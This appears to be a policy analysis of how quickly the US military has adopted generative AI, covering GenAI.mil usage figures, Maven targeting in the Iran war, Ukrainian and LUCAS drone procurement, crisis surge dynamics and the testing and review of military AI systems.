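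In the summer of 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The contracts established relationships with the developers but didn't give its staff a model to use. In August, Stiles and Netessine (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, estimated that generative AI could raise the department's output by as much as 17 percent but warned that the rollout would take years.

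GenAI.mil opened four months later, on December 9, with a version of Google's Gemini approved for sensitive but unclassified information. Hegseth emailed all military personnel, civilians and contractors to say it was available on their desktops, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Some staff knew nothing about it at launch, and Fortune (2026) cites earlier reporting that the rollout was hasty. By early February, 1.1 million people had used it.

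The department took three years to offer a popular consumer product to its whole workforce, then only two months to reach the first million users. The friction thesis predicts the long wait, but the fast uptake is harder to explain. Michael says leaders "blew through" the unclear rules. If so, much of the delay came from rules that a determined leader could change. Some of the delay was technical, though, because early models were less useful and the department needed versions that could run in a secure government cloud.

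### Counting regular users

GenAI.mil's growth slowed after the first rush. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports 1.2 million users in April, and Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reports almost 1.7 million by July 2. Mazol still cited 1.7 million on September 22. The next day Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that up to 2 million people used the platform each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Weekly users can't outnumber total users, so Mazol may have been repeating the July total, or one of the two officials was wrong.

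Claims about daily use differ even more. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day," while Mazol said in September that about half a million seemed to.

The number of prompts, or typed requests, helps to judge between Michael's figure and Mazol's. CDO Magazine (2026) reports that GenAI.mil had processed more than 57 million prompts by May 22, about 115 working days after launch. That is roughly 500,000 a day, so even if each user typed only one prompt a day, the platform averaged at most about half a million users per working day. Use would have had to triple within three weeks to reach Michael's figure, so he was probably counting everyone who had tried the platform. Mazol's lower figure is plausible for September if use kept growing over the summer.

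Half a million people is still about one-sixth of the workforce and more than six times the number who used generative AI before GenAI.mil. This is strong evidence of regular use, the stage after access. Many in the rest of the workforce, such as mechanics, have little reason to use a chatbot at work. But training hasn't kept up. In June, about 50,000 people, roughly 3 percent of users at the time, had signed up to learn how to use the tools, and there was a waiting list.

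### The 103,000 agents

Kelly's *Gemini for Government* (2026) reports that Google added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil on March 10, 2026. The tool lets staff build an AI agent by describing what they want in ordinary language. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026), a Pentagon official confirmed the widely repeated figure that staff had created more than 103,000 agents in less than five weeks.

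The total appears sound, but it doesn't show much about adoption. An agent that someone creates in ten minutes and nobody opens again counts as much as one that a whole command relies on.

The same official reported 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. That is about 11 sessions per agent on average, but the typical agent probably had far fewer, because a popular one can have thousands of sessions a week. Just 90 agents with 2,000 sessions a week each could account for all of the 180,000 weekly sessions that the official reported for mid-April, with the other 102,900 agents unused.

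Use may also have been falling by then. A total of 1.1 million sessions in about five weeks implies an average of at least 220,000 a week, well above the current rate of 180,000 that the official gave. Heavy experimentation in the first month would produce this pattern. The figures published in May don't show whether use fell, because they give a total of only 870,000 sessions, and a running total can't drop below the earlier 1.1 million. Either the two offices counted different things or the later figure was out of date. By late June the Pentagon's AI office was claiming "hundreds of thousands" of agents, again without saying how many people used each one.

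The popular agents mostly do staff work. They draft after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Others describe images or analyze financial data. A person is supposed to review each draft before submitting it.

Officials describe large time savings. Michael said a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time could take five. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI, as saying one agent cut a cyber task in the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Another cut a reporting process for World Cup security from 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

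These results all come from people who built or promoted the tools, and none of these people says how much time went into checking the output. Hetrick's example from the 101st is the most convincing because his team worked in a tent at Fort Campbell alongside the officers who had the problem. It also shows why such gains may spread more slowly than licenses, which can reach three million people in a day. The team had to learn the unit's work, build the agent with its officers and enlist them to persuade others.

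Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon research official, told DefenseScoop that there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains. He compared the task to measuring what computers and Microsoft Word had saved over typewriters. He also said that a staff that had lost colleagues to the government's resignation program used GenAI.mil to write a required report and considered it their best in five years. Staff cuts may therefore explain part of the enthusiasm, since an understaffed office has good reason to try a new tool and to accept a draft that it would once have spent longer checking.

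### New models within 30 days

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy set the 30-day target for adopting newly released models, and a presidential memorandum in June repeated it. In February the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, but staff did not get access until August 31, when xAI's Grok was also added. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, calls the addition "long-anticipated."

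Updating an existing supplier's model was faster than adding a new supplier, which took more than six months. According to the blog of SoftwareSeni, a software company, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil eight weeks after commercial customers got it. If the blog is right, the update took almost twice as long as the rule allows but was still very quick for the Pentagon. The difference in speed supports the argument that a shared platform saves time.

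The strategy's larger projects did worse. The department had promised first demonstrations of its priority AI projects by July. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August.

Classified networks are a harder test than office software because most combat planning takes place on them. On May 1, after the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026) lists the companies with classified-network agreements as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Almost five months later, Mazol still described spreading frontier models across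 the secret and top-secret networks as future work. Claude was already running on classified networks through Maven. The May agreements allowed the department to use more models but did not by themselves deliver them to units.

A shortage of computing power causes part of the delay. Mazol said in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) that the department can't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data. Building its own takes time, and Kane and Chaudhry say accrediting a government facility takes 6 to 18 months, or more than two years if it is classified or complex.

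Security approval for software is also still slow. In ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), Stanley says that the department has cut the time to choose a vendor from months to less than ten days, but that an authorization to operate can still take up to 18 months. If choosing a vendor used to take six months and now takes a week, an 18-month authorization means the total wait falls only from 24 months to a little over 18. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which nobody reported an authorization in less than six months.

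The offices meant to guide the use of the new tools have lagged as well. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of 64 planned steps toward responsible military AI were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates this work didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because its organizers were busy writing guidance on generative AI.

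### Maven before the Iran war

Maven matters more to military power than GenAI.mil because armed forces use it to choose and strike targets. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started the project in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and built a system that combines satellite images, radar, drone video, intercepted signals and other data from more than 150 sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). American forces used it during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul and in 2022 to supply Ukraine with target coordinates.

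Maven took nine years to go from experiment to permanent program. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, Hicks's successor, ordered the department to make it a program of record by the end of September, which gives it a protected place in future budgets. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports that the limit on Palantir's contract had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in 2025.

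Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol, who linked the increase to the war with Iran. Tom's Hardware reported only 20,000 active users in March. Mazol's figures may be higher because he counted everyone with an account.

The Marine Corps shows how uneven the spread still is. Under an agreement that took effect on October 1, every Marine command can use Maven, whereas the previous license covered only some commands and one secret network. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that about 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training summit. That is about 3 percent of the active-duty force. But the Marines have also replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, a small change that goes beyond access and use.

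### Reading the target counts

Supporters of military AI cite several numbers from Maven, each measuring something different. One comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, the Washington think tank whose drone estimate Steckler cites.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 targets a day, then 1,000 with computer vision, then 5,000 with Claude (Steckler) | Targets processed, according to one official | Whether they were correct, new or worth striking |
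| 1,000 recommendations an hour (Tom's Hardware) | What the software can produce | How many a person accepted |
| About 20 people matching a cell of 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war (Tom's Hardware) | Staff needed for a similar output | The quality of that output |
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran (CSIS) | Targets struck with Maven's help | How many would have been struck without it |
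| 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper) | Targets struck | Whether the strikes served the war's aims |
| 60 percent accuracy, against 84 percent for human analysts (Kane and Chaudhry) | Objects identified correctly in 2024 tests | How Maven performed in 2026 |

Target processing probably didn't limit the bombing for most of the campaign. At 5,000 a day, Maven could have processed 190,000 targets in 38 days. American forces struck 13,000, or about 340 a day. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours but only about 2,000 in the first 96, so the rate fell to around 330 a day and stayed close to that average. Aircraft, munitions, approvals or a shortage of worthwhile targets must have mattered more after the first day. Processing extra targets may still have helped, since commanders could choose the best ones or recheck old ones.

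It is also hard to say how much AI sped up the opening attack. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was a little more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces reached the 2003 pace without machine learning, so both claims can be true only if "possible" takes account of staff or preparation time. The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 suggests that Maven's main gain may be that a much smaller staff can prepare a large attack.

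Officials disagree about how large a role Maven played in choosing targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first day. Michael said in June that a specialized group draws up target lists "independent of AI," and that AI helps decide when to strike targets people have already chosen. If he is right, Maven mostly sped up scheduling and the matching of aircraft to targets. Michael had an interest in reassuring the public, but no published record shows which account is more accurate.

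The accuracy figures are a reason not to judge Maven by speed alone. In the 2024 tests, it got 40 percent of objects wrong, compared with 16 percent for human analysts. The software has changed a great deal since, and identifying an object is only one step toward approving a strike, so these figures don't imply that 40 percent of the strikes in Iran were wrong. Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody can say what the share was. The figure of 5,000 a day may be out of date too, since it depended on Claude, which the Pentagon may no longer use for targeting.

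One strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, including 120 children. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and unconnected databases rather than a specific AI error. The Pentagon had sped up one part of targeting while the data it relied on remained poor, which is the danger Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument predicts.

Supply is another limit. Stanley praised the 13,000 strikes as "using AI at scale," but he asked whether the department's supply chains could support that pace for months or years. He said the department was good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply and procurement data. An official at the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's main supplier, said in October that some weapon parts take two to five years to reach the troops, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission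 AI* (2026). Better predictions could help the agency order parts earlier, but manufacturers would still have to make them.

Steckler doubts that faster targeting brought strategic success or changed how America fights. He compares the 13,000 targets to the hundreds of thousands of attack sorties over Vietnam, which were a notoriously poor measure of progress. He also suspects that targeting may be easier to automate than the parts of war that would need to change for a transformation. Maven could still have had a military effect, since destroying launchers sooner may have saved lives on American bases even if the campaign failed to achieve its aims. But the Pentagon has published no estimate of such effects, so the strike count is being used as a substitute.

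### Other armed forces

NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025. The alliance said the purchase took six months from when it stated its requirements, which is exceptionally fast for an organization that must satisfy 32 governments. Like the Marines, it bought a product that someone else had spent years developing. Copying a finished system is much quicker than creating one, which is a reason to doubt that a state can keep a long lead in military software.

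Britain's experience looks more like America's before GenAI.mil. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee found a gap between the Ministry of Defence's ambitions for AI and what it was doing. The ministry announced a partnership with Palantir that September, but like the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, the agreement is weak evidence of daily use. Weekly data on how many British staff use AI, and for which tasks, would show whether mass use requires an order as forceful as Hegseth's or would have come anyway as staff got used to chatbots at home.

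China may have started with the same kind of work. The People's Liberation Army's request for a DeepSeek-based system included translation and document writing, which are among the easiest tasks for any headquarters to hand over to AI.

### Whether the friction broke

People who think generative AI escaped the usual delays can point out that a sixth of the department was using AI almost every day within a year, that selecting a vendor takes days, and that a targeting system doubled its users in eight months. Experts had expected the rollout to take years. Their strongest point is that rules that had held back generative AI since 2023 gave way within weeks once the department's leaders wanted them to.

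The alternative explanation is that software spread quickly where little had to change. A staff officer who drafts a report with Gemini still writes it for the same commander, in the same format, and needs the same approvals. Many people had already learned to use chatbots at home, the tool ran on computers they already had, and it threatened no squadron, ship or promotion. Horowitz's theory predicts quick adoption in these conditions, because the cost was small by Pentagon standards and the tool required little organizational change. Progress was slower on classified networks, the priority projects and logistics, where more had to change.

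The second explanation fits the evidence better, but if its supporters decide after every success that little had to change, no success could count against it. Maven is the hardest case for them because it did change how staffs prepare strikes. They can answer that it took nine years and grew fastest during a war. Electrification also spread quickly after long preparation, so a rapid final year is weak evidence that the whole process has become short. Still, nine years is much less than the several decades that some of Ding and Dafoe's electrical technologies needed.

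The simplest version of the friction thesis, that armed forces always adopt new technology slowly, is wrong for office software. Fast adoption matters for competition with China even if the gains are modest, because a Chinese analyst who reads that 1.7 million American personnel use frontier models may not know how many of them use the models for routine work such as drafting job descriptions.

Better data could settle much of the argument, and the Pentagon probably already has some of it. The department could publish how many people have used each agent and what share of them still use it after three months. It could also report how many days each new model takes to go from public release to unclassified, secret and top-secret networks. Those figures would show whether the 30-day rule is changing anything beyond the easiest case.

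The Marine Corps's new license offers a chance to measure how much time Maven saves, because some commands have used it for a year while others are only starting. Researchers could compare how long both groups take to produce the same report, including corrections, and how many errors remain. If the commands that have used Maven for a year also need fewer people or approvals, that would be good evidence that procedures have changed.

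For targeting, the most useful record would follow a sample of proposed targets from detection to the result of the strike. It would show how many targets were rejected by analysts, how many were approved by commanders, how many later proved wrong and how long each step took. Comparing this record with the same information from teams working without Maven could show whether Maven helped a force reach correct decisions faster without making more mistakes, which a count of 5,000 targets a day can't show.

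## Whether a crisis could turn unused AI capacity into military power quickly

The Pentagon's restrictions on generative AI gave way within weeks once its leaders insisted, even without a war to hurry them. A government that feared defeat would have much stronger reasons to set its procedures aside. A military that adopts AI slowly in peacetime might therefore adopt it quickly under threat, so a cautious rival has to prepare for the force it could face in a year as well as the current one.

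How fast a force could change depends on its country's latent capacity, meaning the models, compute, engineers and factories that the country could turn to military use but has not. In the United States this includes the frontier models, the data centers that run them, the people who maintain them, electronics plants that could make drone parts, and software that the armed forces have licensed but few units have learned to use. Existing skills also matter. Ukraine's Palyanitsa cruise missile went from concept to prototype in a year and a half, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, probably because the country already had experts in engines, rockets and drones.

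### The comparison with nuclear latency

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build one. Japan is the usual example because it has reactors, separated plutonium and skilled engineers but no bomb. Analysts estimate a state's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough material for one weapon. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time at about a year. Latent AI capacity resembles nuclear latency in one important way, which is that a state can keep the option of a weapon open without paying for an arsenal or alarming its neighbors as much as an arsenal would.

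The comparison with nuclear technology fails in other ways. Uranium fuel for an ordinary power station needs further enrichment before it can go into a bomb, and inspectors can look for that step, but a model that plans deliveries for a supermarket chain can plan them for an army the next day. Daily civilian use also keeps AI capacity in working order, because customers find faults and engineers stay in practice.

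AI capacity is also much harder to measure than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, but no fixed number of chips corresponds to a given amount of military power. A nuclear test also marks a clear threshold, whereas a headquarters can come to rely on AI so gradually that no one can say when it became a different kind of force.

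Private companies own most of America's AI capacity. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies fill government orders first, but nobody has established whether it could make a developer retrain a model for a use the developer opposes. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 came during a dispute over contract terms, and a company might well behave differently if American cities were under threat. Its engineers might volunteer or resign, and it is harder for a government to make people maintain software than to seize the data center that runs it.

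### What an order can shorten

Leaders can quickly change approvals, budgets, trials and the amount of risk a force accepts, because these depend on decisions. Components, factories, trained people, doctrine and logistics take longer because they require physical work or practice. Ukraine's record since 2022 is the best test of this distinction, because CSIS estimated how long each stage took before and after the Russian invasion.

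| Stage | Before 2022 | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3–20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Approval for use | 1–2 years | Often 2 weeks for drones, up to 3 months for other weapons |
| Contract | 6–12 months | 1–6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2–5 years | 3–12 months |

Ukraine's well-known two-week figure covers only approval, and a drone approved that quickly still needs 4 to 18 months for a contract and delivery. That is still much faster than the old system, which took three and a half to eight years to get a finished prototype to the troops. But part of the improvement comes from a change in what Ukraine buys. The older figures mostly describe weapons from state-owned factories, while many of the newer ones describe cheap products that private companies had nearly finished.

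Ukraine also got approval down to two weeks by dropping most of the old process. CSIS explains that a new weapon now needs only the last step, a permission to operate that expires when the war ends. The defense ministry has suspended many flight and maintenance rules for small and single-use drones until three months after martial law ends, according to its *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*. UNN's *Ministry of Defense changes approach to codification and accelerates arms supply* reports that the ministry will now buy drones based on a quality certificate that the manufacturer issues itself. The manufacturer is then responsible for any faults, but it is soldiers who discover them when using the drones.

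Even an existential threat took time to produce these changes. Russia first invaded in 2014, but after eight years of limited war in the east, Ukraine's procurement system was still largely Soviet. Between 2014 and 2020, the system met only 13 percent of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment. After 2022, senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted small drones that pilots fly by video, and later resisted drones on fiber-optic cables, because both seemed too primitive. In October 2023, twenty months into the full-scale war, Ukrainska Pravda (2023) quoted Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defense minister, announcing that approval time had fallen from up to several months to a few days. Officials have an interest in making such reforms sound complete, and CSIS found that some approvals still took three months.

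The number of factories grew faster than the division implies. Fedorov says in *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* that Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers at the time of the invasion and now has more than 500. A small workshop can assemble a simple drone, so the need to build factories is a serious obstacle only for some products. But Ukrainian workshops could keep buying Chinese motors, batteries and chips. Steckler points out that American drone makers also depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, so a war with China would create the political will for mass production while cutting off many of the parts.

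In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues that no state can copy Ukraine's system in peacetime, because it relies on public donations for weapons and on people who accept great personal risk. He thinks other states could still adopt parts of it, such as placing software engineers close to combat units.

### How fast LUCAS was

The United States has a faster case in LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. The $30 million contract for it came in the summer of 2025. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) dates its first use in combat to February 28, 2026, and CNA's *US debuts LUCAS kamikaze drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement* puts that eight months after the drone's public unveiling.

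Both counts start late. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office promoted the drone, says in *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon* (Altman, 2026) that the proposal reached him in May 2024, which makes the wait about 21 months. The $30 million came from a fund for projects that have already finished development, and Iran had done much of the design work years earlier. Twenty-one months is still very quick for the Pentagon, but a state won't always have a proven enemy design to copy.

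Political decisions removed much of the delay. Horowitz recalls no real opposition, but nobody had budgeted for such a weapon, so his team had to find tens of millions of dollars and persuade Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary, that it was worth the risk. Current and former officials told the Wall Street Journal, in an article To Vima republished as *America's best new weapon in Iran is a drone inspired by Iran*, that Hegseth's decision in August 2025 to abandon the old requirements process made rapid deployment possible. Because all this happened before the war with Iran began, LUCAS counts against the view that only a major war can overcome the Pentagon's procedures. Horowitz takes it as proof that the department can move fast "when it chooses to."

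Producing large numbers is taking longer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported the mass-production plan on March 17, seventeen days after the drone's first combat use. A former official told the Journal that five manufacturers would each be able to build 300 drones a month, or 1,500 in total. Russia launches about 4,000 modified Shaheds at Ukraine every month. The Marine Corps had ordered around 6,000 LUCAS drones for the Pacific, which would take four months to build at the full planned rate, but the drones went to the Middle East when the war with Iran began.

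Factories that fit in shipping containers might eventually help. In November the robotics company Machina won an 18-month, $9 million contract to show that it can build LUCAS drones at remote sites, as Altman (2026) reports in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*. Each production cell can make one airframe every two to five days, according to UA.News' *Machina receives $9 million for containerized production of LUCAS airframes*, so the company would need 20 to 50 cells to make 300 a month. It would still need engines and electronics from elsewhere.

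LUCAS also has not faced the conditions it would meet in a war with China. An electronic warfare expert told the Journal that there is no meaningful GPS jamming in the Middle East. A fast program has given the United States a useful drone that works against weakened Iranian defenses, but the Marines ordered it for a different purpose.

### What takes longer

Western governments had operated the F-16 fighter for more than forty years when the United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have it, so no new technology was needed. Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterward, and the first aircraft arrived fifteen months after the decision, in August 2024. Steckler writes that Ukraine needed several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently. Bolder decisions by the donors might have saved some of that time, but they couldn't have given pilots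 years of experience in a Western jet.

American forces have had similar trouble in their own wars. In Iraq and Afghanistan, units urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and delays of several years in supplying them led to hundreds of deaths. The Army and Marine Corps also took years to begin serious work on new doctrine for fighting insurgents. Soldiers' deaths alone may therefore not be enough to make the Pentagon hurry, though these were limited wars and don't show how it would behave if the country's survival were at stake.

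Better technology can sometimes shorten slow work such as training. Steckler reports that soldiers in Ukraine say a drone pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective. The AI guidance that Joshi described takes about 30 minutes to learn. In a crisis, a force with such guidance could use recruits it would otherwise have to train for months. But it would have fewer people who could take over when jamming or a software fault made the guidance useless.

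Rushing a weapon into service can also make it unreliable. The M-16 rifle reached American troops in Vietnam quickly and often jammed in combat. Many soldiers lacked cleaning kits, and a House subcommittee that investigated in 1967 criticized the Army for changing the gunpowder without test results to justify it. Trials of the original rifle and ammunition gave little evidence of how the combination that troops carried would perform. A military AI system could fail in the same way if a developer updated the model after the military had tested it. During the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and Steckler notes that it lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire.

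Steckler concludes that a total war with a major power would remove most barriers to military AI, but perhaps too late. Budgets would pass and reviews would shrink. The government set up the War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor, but by then the country had spent two years supplying allies and preparing for war. The next war might not allow as much time to prepare. Experts told the Journal that in simulated wars with China, the United States ran out of critical munitions in two weeks or less. At full planned output, production of the LUCAS drone would add only about 700 drones in that time.

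### Whether software is the exception

Software needs no engines, rare earths or assembly line, and American companies already run some of the best models. Government officials told CSIS that in Ukraine, new software capabilities appeared within weeks and worked with equipment already in use. Updates could also improve weapons in storage. Horowitz says the missions the LUCAS drone can perform are "a software question as much as a hardware question," so an update might let existing drones hit moving targets without returning to a factory.

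This is a good reason to expect the surge to be fastest in cyber operations, intelligence and staff work. GenAI.mil gained its first million users in about two months of peacetime. In a crisis, the government could also take over commercial data centers, which would be much faster than building its own.

Steckler agrees that software is easier to spread, but he expects trust and computing power to limit its spread. Ukraine runs its military software on Western cloud services, domestic data centers and computers near the front, and this arrangement is already under strain. A military that commandeered a data center would also need to connect it securely to classified information. Software can speed up only its own part of a war. In Iran, targeting soon outpaced the strikes. An army that expanded its software in a month could still run out of missiles to carry out its plans.

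The software argument is therefore strongest where the result is digital, such as shutting down a network, or where a force already has unused weapons and trained crews. It gives much weaker support for the claim that a peacetime army could become "AI-first" in a few weeks.

### The fear of moving second

A head start matters far more when a surge is fast. The ability to surge quickly may therefore reassure the state that has it, but its rival has to consider what happens if it starts late. Suppose two states can each complete a surge in 90 days, and each needs 60 days to notice that the other has begun. If the second state starts as soon as it notices, it is only a third of the way through when the first finishes. If a surge takes three years, the same 60-day delay leaves the second state about 95 percent of the way through when the first finishes.

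Friction therefore adds to stability here by giving a rival time to notice and respond. Software leaves less time for this because it shortens the surge and makes its start harder to detect. If detection took 100 days in the first example, one side would finish its surge before the other had started.

European governments faced a version of this problem in 1914. German war plans depended on defeating France before Russia could fully mobilize, so when Russia ordered general mobilization at the end of July, German leaders had a strong reason not to wait. In 2009, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that abolishing nuclear weapons would create a similar problem, because the former nuclear powers would keep plans to rebuild their arsenals at short notice and any serious crisis would become a race to rearm.

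Unequal surge speeds would make the fear worse. Ruzic describes China as having established channels for moving commercial AI into military use, while Western states improvise them in emergencies. He infers this from public signs because outsiders can't observe the institutions. If American leaders believed it, they might want to start early to make up for being slower. Chinese leaders who had read about LUCAS could conclude that the United States was faster, and each government could then decide that it was too risky to wait because the other would surge faster.

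A surge would also bring untested systems into use during a crisis, when operators would still be learning them and leaders would have the least time to investigate a strange result. Faults in the M-16 killed some of the soldiers who carried it. During a standoff between nuclear powers, a fault in software that interprets an opponent's movements could start a war.

Steckler doubts that commanders would field equipment that puts their own troops at unacceptable risk, and he expects a wartime force to buy large numbers of cheap, simple systems, most of them under a pilot's control. That seems likely for drones but less likely for decision software, whose mistakes may harm people far from the officer who approved it, and which can look finished when it is first delivered.

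### Deterrence without deployment

Unused capacity could also make a crisis less likely. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell proposed that states could abolish nuclear weapons and still deter each other, because an attacker would know that its victim could rebuild. By the same reasoning, a state with strong AI companies might not need to field many AI weapons in peacetime, because a rival would know that an attack would set those companies to work against it. Both sides would then avoid some of the cost and danger of deployed systems.

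Unused AI capacity deters a rival only if the rival expects a long war. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that the United States could outproduce them, but they attacked anyway, hoping to gain so much at the start that Washington would negotiate before its factories could turn the war. A Chinese leader who thought he could take Taiwan in a few weeks might similarly expect the war to end before American data centers could affect it.

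There is little recent evidence on whether unused capacity deters adversaries. When the first LUCAS drone squadron formed in December 2025, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said it set conditions for "using innovation as a deterrent," according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025). But the squadron was a fielded force already in the region, and less than three months later the United States used the drones to attack Iran. The case is therefore almost no evidence of whether unused capacity would have deterred anyone.

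Whether unused AI capacity calms or worsens a crisis probably depends less on how fast a state can turn it into military power than on whether the state could still do so after being attacked. A government confident that it could has less reason to act first. The LUCAS arrangement helps because the government owns the design and can give it to several manufacturers in different places. Frontier AI is more vulnerable because a few very large data centers hold much of the country's computing power, and a rival that feared an American surge would know which sites to attack.

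## Whether slow adoption protects safety evaluation

A military that adopts AI slowly might have time to find the technology's faults. If a targeting tool takes two years to reach troops, testers could try it in rain, against decoys and under jamming, and engineers could fix what failed before thousands of people relied on it. A force that did this in peacetime would also have less untested software to rush into use in a crisis.

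Good tests take time, but a delay helps only if someone uses it for testing. Leaders in a hurry may also cut tests first, because canceling a trial is easier than building a factory. Troops tired of waiting may use unreviewed tools. The American evidence supports the first two objections much better than the third.

### What a formal review checks

Several kinds of review can apply to a US military AI system. Before a major weapons program enters full production, the law requires operational testing, in which troops of the kind who will use the weapon try it under realistic conditions. An independent director of operational test and evaluation reports the results to Congress. A security authorization covers whether software would endanger the network it runs on. In a legal review, military lawyers decide whether troops could use a new weapon within the laws of war, which prohibit weapons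 that cannot be aimed at a specific military target.

The fourth review comes from Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding, although some defensive systems are exempt. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," as Breaking Defense reported. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the process works. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about which weapons have gone through it.

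These reviews are poorly suited to general models. A chatbot that drafts staff estimates isn't a weapon, so it may need only the security authorization, which doesn't establish whether its answers are right. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but the wide range is a reason for caution. An office can't assume that a model that does well on one task will do well on the office's own tasks.

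### The missing revision of Directive 3000.09

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, and required yearly reviews after that. By early December there was no public sign of a revised directive, so it isn't known whether one exists or what it changes.

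The Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine envisions future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If people move from starting actions to monitoring them, tests before fielding will have to catch errors that a person might once have caught.

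NSPM-11 could lead to either more testing or less. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, orders standard testing methods within 120 days, and calls for an AI test range if Congress pays for one. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum doesn't assign this assurance work to a specific office or direct any money to it.

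Definitions may matter as much as the formal requirements. The 2023 directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it only engages targets a person has selected, and such weapons generally don't need the senior review. A small change in wording could therefore exempt a class of weapons from that review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors updating the definitions over replacing them.

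According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, he asked Hegseth how the update would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American troops, and whether the department had studied how an enemy might deliberately cause an accident to turn an ally against American bases. To answer the second question, testers would have to try to provoke the weapon into hitting the wrong target, which is a different exercise from measuring its accuracy.

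### Time that nobody used for testing

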